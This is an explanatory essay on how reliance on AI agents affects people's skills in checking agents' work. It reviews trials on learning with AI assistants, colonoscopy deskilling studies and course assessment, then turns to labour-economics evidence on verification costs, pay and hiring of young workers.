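The expected answers are harder to get right. An agent tends to repeat its misunderstandings in its own tests, so the first agent would probably have treated €485 as a match for €500 with no fee. But an agent with access to the card processor's contract could find the 3% fee and write the correct test case without the accountant's help. The independent evidence a check needs can come from a document or a measurement as well as from a person.

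Liu and colleagues describe increasing automation in feedback design, including systems that revise their own criteria as they gain experience. They also cite research in which models sometimes made their work worse when they tried to correct it without outside evidence, but could improve it when errors were reliably identified. The agents that Chen and colleagues used as researchers had outside evidence from benchmarks that people had chosen for them.

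If an agent proposes the cases, somebody still has to confirm the answers. The accountant might do this by reading a table of 20 rows, which is quicker than reading the script and requires no programming. But if she approves a row that treats €480 as a match for a €500 sale, the loop will enforce that mistake every month.

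## How the skills are learned and lost

The accountant could write test cases for her reconciliation because she had done it by hand for years. An agent now does it every month. After five years of approving its results, she may have forgotten how some of the awkward cases work, and a successor who has never reconciled an account may not know what to look for.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt with industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades because the automation has removed the practice that maintained it. The failures left for the operator also tend to be unfamiliar, so automating routine work raises the demands on the person supervising it, as Alenezi summarises the argument. Bainbridge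 added that many operators of her day had run their plants by hand, and that later generations would not have the same skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training.

People who check agents' work are in a similar position, although a faulty reconciliation may not set off an alarm the way a failing plant usually does. They also need only some of the old skills. The accountant had to understand reconciliations to catch the hidden card fees, but she did not have to be quick at pairing entries.

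Losing a skill is different from never learning it. The accountant would probably relearn a forgotten rule faster than a beginner could learn it, and she would at least know the rule existed. The best evidence on learning skills comes from programming, and the best-known evidence on losing them comes from medicine.

### Learning a new library with and without AI

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a randomised trial with 52 programmers who used Python at least once a week. None had used Trio, a library of ready-made code that lets a program do other work while it waits for something slow, such as a download. Half could use a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and write complete solutions. The other half had only instructions and web search. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second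 while other functions run. They then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

Participants who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower on average (p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the available points, although the paper reports 17%. They did not finish significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

The quiz covered concepts, code reading and debugging (working out why code fails). The gap was largest for debugging and smallest for code reading. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for those with AI. Programmers can learn the library's main ideas by fixing some of these errors. For example, leaving out `await` produces a warning, and to get rid of it, a programmer has to learn how Trio pauses and resumes functions. This explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't vary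 the number of errors separately from AI use.

The researchers also watched the screen recordings and found six ways of using the assistant.

| How participants used AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
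| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

These scores average about 51% when weighted by the number of people, which implies an average of about 66% for the group without AI. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, so they learned about as much as people without AI. The other 12 averaged 33%. But participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked about concepts may have been better at learning. The groups are also tiny, with the 86% coming from only two people.

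The trial lasted about an hour, so it shows what people learned from one sitting with an unfamiliar tool but provides little evidence about how a career develops. Participants also had little reason to study the library, because they received a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, much as people are in many workplaces.

### Trials with agents, and a contrary result

Shen and Tamkin expected agents to reduce learning further because agents require even less of the user. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested a related question by randomly giving 54 computer science students either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that supplied only short, generic pieces of code. Each student had up to 50 minutes to build a web version of a game similar to noughts and crosses. The students then answered questions about their own code and had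 20 minutes to add features to it with only the chatbot.

Students who used the agent built better websites in less time but understood them much less well. When they extended their code, they did slightly better than the chatbot group, but worse once the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first version. The agent had apparently left its users with better code that they found harder to change. The adjusted result needs some caution, because the agent affected the quality of the first version. The experiment also tested only whether students understood one program, not whether they had become better programmers.

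*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, 2026) tested 55 students who wrote short C programs using either ChatGPT or ordinary web search. The ChatGPT group scored 89% on the programs and the search group scored 69%. On questions about the work, the ChatGPT group scored 41% immediately and 39% two days later, while the search group scored 53% and 52%. Both groups forgot very little over the two days, so the ChatGPT users seem to have taken in less to begin with.

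AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been free to use AI while studying and writing scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the other students, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they scored 3.9 points higher than the other students, who averaged 50%.

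Most of the students who used AI worked with it, often by asking it to explain concepts. Only 9% mainly had it write for them. The students who used AI got higher marks on their first essays than those who didn't, but the advantage had disappeared when they wrote another essay a week later without help.

The two trials' results may differ because AI replaced different activities. The students spent less time writing and more time reading and searching, and the test covered what they had read. The programmers avoided errors that would have taught them to debug. The students' payment also depended on their performance, so they had a reason to learn.

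How much people learn from working with AI may also depend on what they already know. Contractor and Reyes cite a study in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, but junior ones did not. A senior lawyer can compare the AI's draft with the one they would have written and notice where the AI's is better.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a study in which people solved logic puzzles before, during and after having access to AI. People who asked the AI for help did worse once it was gone, and worse than their results with it would have predicted. Those who tried harder to solve puzzles themselves while AI was available improved more. Participants chose how hard to try, so the difference in improvement may partly reflect motivation.

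### Do experts lose skills they already have?

In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and usually removes them. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced AI that marks suspicious areas on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

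Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After the clinics introduced it, the doctors found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations on days without AI, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the drop, a few months of using it part of the time noticeably weakened the skills of very experienced specialists.

A before-and-after comparison can't establish that, because the detection rate depends on the patients as well as the doctors. Doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones. If the share of older patients fell by ten percentage points, the detection rate would fall by about two points even if every doctor worked as before. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they could not adjust for differences that the clinics did not record. For example, the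 reason for the examination was unknown for 35% of patients before the change and 40% afterwards.

Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists. Including examinations with AI, they did nearly twice as many colonoscopies of the kind studied as before. Doctors may have hurried, but the study had no record of how long they spent looking. The two clinics with the highest detection rates beforehand also had the largest drops, which could happen if their earlier rates were partly luck.

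Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations. The rate had been higher without AI a few months earlier, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. AI usually raises detection in trials, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that trials may exaggerate AI's benefits because doctors who are used to AI do worse without it.

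Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly choosing some doctors to start using AI and others to continue without it, then comparing their unaided examinations over the same months. The Polish clinics used the date to decide which patients were examined with AI, but every doctor used it, so the clinics had no comparison group of doctors working without it.

Later evidence is more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, performed before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped.

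| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The percentages are the share of examinations in which the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. Neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a growth were 7% lower in the last period, with a 95% interval from 24% lower to 12% higher. This is consistent with a small loss, but not with a lasting one as large as the 31% drop in the odds that Budzyń and colleagues estimated. However, the Norwegian study and theirs counted different growths, and neither had a comparison group.

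Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish drop may have been real but temporary. The Polish doctors alternated between days with AI and days without it, and may have looked less carefully on the days without it. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether. If so, the Polish doctors had lost some attention or motivation but could still do the job.

Neither study closely matches work with agents. The doctors still performed every examination themselves, whereas the accountant no longer does any pairing, so her skills may fade more than theirs.

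Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (December 2025). Some feared losing the deeper technical skills they needed to judge Claude's work, a problem the company called a "paradox of supervision". Some deliberately did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Their answers are useful evidence of what experienced users notice, but the survey didn't test whether anyone's skills had declined.

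### Can people learn to check without doing the work?

If agents do the work that used to train beginners, and firms hire fewer beginners, it would help if people could learn to evaluate work without first learning to do it. People in some occupations already do. Airport screeners learn to find weapons by looking at many images of luggage, deciding whether each contains a threat and finding out whether they were right.

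A course on supervising agents could do the same with a collection of agents' results. The collection would need plenty of sound results as well as faulty ones, because students who know that every example contains a fault don't practise deciding whether to be suspicious. The professionals in Ma and colleagues' experiment who missed the label leakage might well have caught it after seeing five examples. A beginner could probably learn to catch it without years of building models.

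But somebody has to know the right answers, and a collection can teach only the kinds of fault it contains. It also can't make people familiar with a particular company's code.

The experiments with programmers suggest that doing some of the work helps people learn to check it. The largest gap in Shen and Tamkin's experiment was in debugging, one of the abilities that checking needs most. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time scored 78% on questions about their code, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. Even the careful reviewers scored lower than the average student with the chatbot, who had to write the code. However, the two people who scored 86% on Shen and Tamkin's quiz had AI write their code and then asked it questions until they understood the code. These experiments don't show how much of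 the work a person must do before they can check it well, and a few months might be enough where people have traditionally spent years.

### What courses teach and assess

Teachers used to infer what students understood from the work they handed in, though this was never entirely reliable. *Explain Your Code* (2026) cites research from before generative AI in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the tests struggled to explain their code. Agents make the inference much less reliable. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, students who knew more about web programming built better websites with a chatbot, but novices did as well as experts with an agent.

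One response is to allow AI and collect other evidence of students' skills. *When AI Can Build It, What Should We Assess?* (Shakiba, 2026) describes a 13-week postgraduate engineering course at the University of Sydney, with 87 students in 17 teams. Students may have agents write code, but they must decide what to build, then inspect and test the result, and review each change before it enters the team's shared code. The second assignment must extend the first, so a team that accepted poor code in the first has to build on it.

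The course collects evidence from the product, the history of how students made it, their tests, their explanations, their written reflections and individual assessments. Each kind of evidence has a known weakness. A good product may be the agent's work, for example, and a student may have invented the explanation in a reflection afterwards. Teachers compare the evidence and question students when it conflicts. A supervised written exam without AI counts for 30% of the marks, and students must score at least 30% on it to pass. Shakiba found it much easier to automate collecting the evidence than interpreting it, which matters when 87 students produce 957 weekly code repositories. The paper describes how the course works but does not test whether its students learned more than others.

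Asking students to explain their code takes a lot of staff time. *Explain Your Code* describes an automated system that questions each student about their own program and then grades the transcript, using a grading component that does not receive the code. *Allowing Generative AI in CS1 with Code Review Interviews* (2026) describes a course that let students use AI freely and interviewed them about their code. Of the students surveyed, 65% agreed that the interviews helped them avoid relying on AI too much, and 18% disagreed. These opinions are encouraging, but people often misjudge how much they have learned.

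Tests without AI can also distinguish people whose practice records look similar. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 on a website that did not enforce limits on AI. Some programmers solved more problems at the first attempt and made fewer quick repairs, which suggests they were using AI, although a programmer who was simply improving would also make fewer repairs. The results are consistent with AI-free qualifying tests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding those who had used it instead of practising.

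### Getting better at using the tool

Studies of courses in using agents have reported quick gains, though on weak measures. In *Agentic Education* (2026), 27 people took a course on Claude Code, and their average rating of their own skills rose from 2.97 to 3.81 out of 5. *Prompt Coach* (2026) reports that 15 professional developers wrote better requests for code after one hour with an AI tutor. They all worked for one organisation, and the study didn't compare the tutor with other ways of teaching.

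People also seem to learn by using the tool. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared people who had signed up for the company's Claude chatbot at least six months earlier with newer users. The longer-term users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, or about 4 points among people doing the same narrow task with the same model in the same country. The longer-term users were also more likely to refine a result with Claude over several messages and less likely to hand over the whole task.

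Claude itself judged whether each conversation had succeeded. Early users may also have been more capable from the start, and people who got poor results may have left. To rule out these explanations, the company would have to follow the same people over time, including those who stopped using Claude. If the 4-point difference comes from practice, that is a useful gain from something people do anyway. But the difference measures success with Claude's help, and a person can get better at obtaining answers without learning to judge them.

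### Keeping in practice

Osmani recommends guessing at a solution before prompting an agent, then reading the agent's changes and trying to predict what might fail (*Agentic Skill Decay*, 2026). Osmani also occasionally suggests working through a problem by hand. This advice comes from experience, and Osmani doesn't test it in the essay.

Indirect evidence supports making a prediction first. Bergh and Vassar cite research in which people often remember information longer when they have to produce or recall it themselves. A prediction also tests the person's own understanding, besides helping to expose the agent's errors. But a beginner who has never heard of card fees can't usefully predict them, and may need to study a few worked cases first.

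The harder problem may be getting people to do it. Students in Balepur and colleagues' experiment recognised that the agent left them with a weaker understanding but still preferred it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Making AI slightly harder to use might work better than relying on people's good intentions. Wu and colleagues found that people asked for AI's help less often when each request cost them more, though an employer that makes its agents slower to use loses some of the time they save.

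Practice by hand does not have to take much of that time. The accountant could reconcile one month a year herself before opening the agent's version. That would take two days instead of the 24 she used to spend each year, and it would give her an independent result to check the agent against. She could choose a month with refunds and disputed payments, since the easy cases would teach her little. Whether once a year is often enough depends on how quickly she forgets, which the learning experiments described here can't show because their longest delay was about a week.

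## What pay and hiring show

The accountant's month of practice helps her catch the next €600 mistake, but it doesn't guarantee her a raise. If most accountants would catch the same mistake, her employer can replace her at the going rate. Pay depends on how useful a skill is, how many people have it and how much of it employers need. *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, compares a crossing guard with an air traffic controller. Both prevent collisions, and a controller could do the guard's job. But the guard would need years of training to do the controller's, so controllers are much harder to replace.

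### More productive reviewers, fewer jobs

Suppose a software company has people review 1,000 of its agents' changes a week. Each reviewer checks 100 changes and earns €1,000 a week, so the company employs ten reviewers and pays €10 per review. If a better tool lets each reviewer check 200 changes a week at the same wage, a review costs €5, and the company may want more reviews.

| Reviews the company wants at €5 | Reviewers it needs |
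|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 |
| 1,400 | 7 |
| 2,000 | 10 |
| 3,000 | 15 |

Halving the price creates jobs only if the company then wants more than twice as many reviews, which economists call elastic demand. If the company wants 1,400, three of the ten reviewers lose their jobs, although each has become twice as productive. Competition for the remaining seven jobs may then push pay down. Imas gives a starker example in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, where ten workers who make calculators become ten times as productive. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm needs only one of the ten.

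### Losing the simple tasks or the expert ones

The reviewers in this example do the same job as before, only faster. Automation often removes some of a job's tasks, and Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect on pay depends on which ones. In their theory, each worker in an occupation must be able to do all the tasks that remain. When automation removes the simple tasks, work that few people can do makes up more of the job, so pay rises and employment falls relative to other occupations. When automation removes the expert tasks, more people qualify, so employment rises and pay falls.

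The main example compares two groups of American clerks who lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, but they still did the problem-solving. Inventory clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing after computers took over tasks such as compiling inventories and calculating prices.

| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
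|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks and bookkeepers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations. They compared official descriptions of each occupation's tasks from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They rated a task as more expert if its description used uncommon words that tend to appear in one field, such as engineering or plumbing. The number of tasks mattered separately, since occupations that lost tasks overall tended to shrink.

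Another possible explanation for the accounting clerks' history is that companies needed only so much bookkeeping, as in the example with 1,400 reviews. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this but rule it out in their model by assuming elastic demand. The higher average wage in 2018 also excludes everyone who had left the occupation by then.

Agents could affect workers differently depending on whether they take over the simple or the expert part of a job. They took over the simple part of the accountant's reconciliation, pairing entries, and left her the card fees and unusual cases. The theory predicts that fewer accountants will do such work, at higher pay. The freelance programmer who used to write scripts for people like her lost the expert part of his work. He can still describe the script and check its results, but many of his former customers can do that themselves.

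Employers can also change which tasks they combine in one job. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans imagines a hospital where AI begins to read the scans. The hospital could have radiologists both advise other doctors and oversee the AI, or it could have a separate specialist oversee the AI. A radiologist who is good at only one of these tasks would do better if they were split.

### When one weak task spoils the result

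*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) studies jobs in which poor work on one task reduces the value of all the others. Its model multiplies the quality of each task to get output, so a zero on any task makes the whole result worthless. The name comes from an earlier model of such work by the economist Michael Kremer, who named it after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

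Following the version that Imas sets out, a worker has h hours to divide among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours spent on it. If a machine does k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker divides the same hours among fewer tasks:

Output = θᵏ × (a × h / (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the worker has eight hours for four tasks, and a is 0.5. If the worker spends two hours on each task, the quality of each task is 1 and output is also 1. The table shows what happens as the firm automates more of the job with machines of different quality.

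| Tasks automated | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output, θ = 0.6 | Output, θ = 1 | Output, θ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.42 | 2.37 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.44 | 4 | 64 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.86 | 4 | 256 |
| 4 | – | 0.13 | 1 | 256 |

Automating two tasks raises output by 44%, even when the machine does them worse than the worker did, because the worker can now spend four hours on each of the others. If the machine improves to quality 1, a firm that keeps the worker on one or two tasks produces four times as much as a firm with no worker. But the worker adds nothing once the machine reaches quality 4, the level the worker can achieve by spending the whole day on one task.

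A worker's value can therefore rise as machines improve and then disappear quickly. Imas adds that a firm has most to gain from automating the last task. A firm that spends $10 million on a tool still has to pay a worker if 19 tasks remain, but it saves the whole salary if the tool automates the only task left.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that forecasts based on the share of a job's tasks that AI can do will overstate job losses when the tasks depend on each other. They assume that people do the remaining tasks better when they have more time. In their formula, doubling the hours always doubles the quality, which is optimistic because a reviewer who has never heard of label leakage won't find it even with twice the time. The firm also needs customers who want the extra output. Gans gives the example of lawyers who no longer review routine documents. They might use the time to give better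 advice and attract more clients, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

### The measurability gap

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) extend the idea of a bottleneck to the whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most kinds of work.) They argue that agents' work is becoming cheap much faster than verification is, so verification will limit growth. In words, their two costs are:

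Cost to automate = complexity of the task ÷ (computing power × available knowledge)

Cost to verify = expert's pay × delay before the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

The first cost keeps falling because computing power and knowledge keep growing. The second cost depends on experience, which takes people years to acquire. The delay before a result is known can be milliseconds for an error in code and years for an investment in a new company. Experience in effect shortens this delay, because an expert can often predict the result.

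An agent takes over a task when automating it costs less than the wage. A firm can afford a human check when verifying the work costs less than the firm is willing to spend. The measurability gap is the share of tasks that agents can do affordably minus the share that people can check affordably. If those shares are 80% and 50%, the gap is 30 percentage points, but more than 30% of tasks may go unchecked. If the checkable 50% includes the 20% of tasks that agents can't do affordably, people can check only 30% of all tasks after an agent has done them. The remaining 50% that agents can do fall into what Catalini and colleagues call the "runaway risk zone", where firms are tempted to use agents without a check.

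Under this theory, being able to check AI's work does not guarantee good pay. If an expert with twice another's experience checks twice as fast but costs three times as much, each check costs 50% more. Catalini and colleagues expect employers to pay for such experts where mistakes are expensive for the employer, as in medicine, finance and defence. Employers may choose not to hire them where the harm falls on other people or appears years later.

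Their conclusion about growth depends on the strong assumption that agents' work counts as production only if people can affordably check it, and that the rest consumes resources without producing anything of value. But unchecked work is often correct. In the online shop, 95% of the agents' changes were sound before anybody looked at them, and customers would have benefited from those changes even if nobody had checked. Unchecked work is worse than no work only if the faulty share does more harm than the rest does good, as could happen in a hospital.

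### Is verification slow because people do it?

Catalini and colleagues' result is partly true by definition. Once a check becomes measurable, such as a test that code must pass, they count it as execution instead of verification. The accountant's rule that the balances must agree to the cent would move from verification to execution when she automated it. The work left to humans would therefore be slow and scarce even if it had shrunk to an hour a month.

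Machines already do a lot of checking in the ordinary sense. Lean checked every step of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge produced with Claude, and many pull requests from agents are reviewed only by other agents. Catalini and colleagues allow for this in an extension of their model, where the cost of an AI check falls as computing power grows. Like Goedecke, they warn that an AI checker may share the first agent's blind spots.

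The more the errors overlap, the more serious this is, and the model assumes a large overlap without measuring it. People also share blind spots, like the 20 professionals who all overlooked the same two defects. A program that checks the result against a bank statement uses independent evidence, no matter who wrote the program.

The need for checks may also shrink. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models work as a series of steps, several of which AI can carry out in a row. People don't instruct the AI or verify its output between those steps, so they check less often as AI becomes reliable enough for longer chains.

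Some verification will stay slow, often for reasons that have little to do with people. If a cheque takes a month to clear, an AI checker has to wait for it too, and it can't check a discount against an agreement nobody recorded. Verification may well be the main bottleneck today, but the theory gives no strong reason to expect people to remain the bottleneck.

### Fewer jobs for young workers

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time American workers a month. The paper ranks occupations by AI exposure, meaning how much language models could help with their tasks.

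Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%.

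The gap came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. It was concentrated in occupations where Anthropic's usage data shows people mostly using Claude to automate tasks. Young workers' employment did not follow this pattern in occupations where people mostly work with Claude.

Critics have proposed other causes. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Other researchers blame remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for several of these factors when they compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed.

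| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates in the occupation | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Interest rates seem to explain almost nothing, but the measure of sensitivity to them uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also changed the results little, which is evidence against over-hiring in that industry as the main cause. The most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic, but they had lost that gain by November 2022 and kept falling behind afterwards.

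Education is a more serious difficulty. Adjusting for the share of graduates halves the gap, and with all three adjustments the gap is no longer statistically significant. Adjusting for education removes some of AI's real effect if AI is best at what formal education teaches, but it correctly removes an effect of the pandemic if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. The data can't distinguish between these two explanations.

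The ADP payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap in the sample was 13.2 points. In the American Community Survey, a large national survey, it was 2.2 points, and the true value could have been zero. The ADP sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations, although government payroll data show a broadly similar pattern.

The timing of the decline suggests more than one cause. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), the same researchers reported that the decline became significant only in 2024 after they controlled for changes at each firm, and concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier decline. Their August summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that estimates with these controls still point in the same direction but have become more sensitive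 to the choice of method.

### Firms that adopted AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, compared firms that use AI with firms that don't, using LinkedIn résumés from about 65 million people at more than 280,000 American firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so.

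Junior employment followed similar trends at adopters and other firms until the end of 2022. Six quarters later, it had fallen about 9% at adopters relative to other firms. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so. As in the payroll data, the drop in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. Adopters also became less likely to list tasks that AI can do in advertisements for junior jobs, as one would expect from Autor and Thompson's theory if simple tasks were disappearing.

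Hosseini and Lichtinger found no evidence that junior employment reacted differently to changes in interest rates at firms that adopted AI than at other firms. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and adopters are much larger on average, so other differences between the two groups could have contributed to the drop in junior employment. The drop also began surprisingly soon after ChatGPT appeared. Firms may have stopped hiring for work they expected AI to take over, and if they overestimated what AI could do, the drop could be temporary.

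Both studies measure age or seniority, not skill. Employers may be keeping experienced people for their judgement, or because leaving a vacancy unfilled is easier than dismissing somebody. If firms need experienced people to supervise agents, hiring fewer beginners now will leave them with fewer such people later.

### What employers pay for judgement

If judgement, review and domain understanding had become scarcer, pay for them should have risen. Payroll records show little sign of this so far. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that base pay hardly differed by AI exposure. Pay rose modestly faster for older new hires in exposed jobs, but it grew more slowly in those jobs for people who stayed with the same firm. These figures exclude bonuses and shares, which make up much of the pay in some exposed occupations, and wages often take years to adjust.

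The records also don't separate pay for judgement from pay for anything else. A developer who switches from writing code to reviewing an agent's code usually keeps the same job title. Gans points out that a job can change substantially while payroll records barely change. To work out what employers pay for reviewing, researchers would need to know how people with the same title spend their time.

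There is some indirect evidence for the value of domain understanding. Autor and Thompson's measure of expertise, based on uncommon words, predicts which occupations pay more, although their data end in 2018. In the ADP data, experienced workers' employment grew faster in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice. This held after adjusting for the share of graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated tacit knowledge partly from how much experience and on-the-job training an occupation requires, and they call the result only suggestive.

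### Experts who grade AI's work

AI developers buy judgement more directly when they pay accountants, doctors or lawyers to write rubrics and grade models' answers. There are few reliable figures on how many people do this work, how much they earn in a year or how long the work lasts. The ADP study covers only full-time employees, so it excludes freelance graders. Advertised hourly rates are a poor substitute because they don't show how many hours graders get or how many applicants get no work.

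Catalini and colleagues argue that the work may not last for any one expert, because experts who check AI's work also produce data that helps to automate it. They call this the codifier's curse. Suppose a developer offers the accountant €5,000 to write rubrics for reconciliations, and she expects to lose €1,000 a year in work for eight years as a result, or €8,000 in total. If nobody else could write them, she should refuse. But if another accountant would accept, she loses the €8,000 either way and might as well take the €5,000. Many experts in that position will compete for the work, which will hold its price down.

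The market for expert graders could continue after any one expert is no longer needed. Tax rules change, and a developer with enough rubrics for reconciliations may next want some for insurance claims. Demand would then favour people who know something that earlier graders haven't written down. Models can increasingly draft rubrics themselves, so experts may only need to correct the drafts, which takes fewer hours than writing them.
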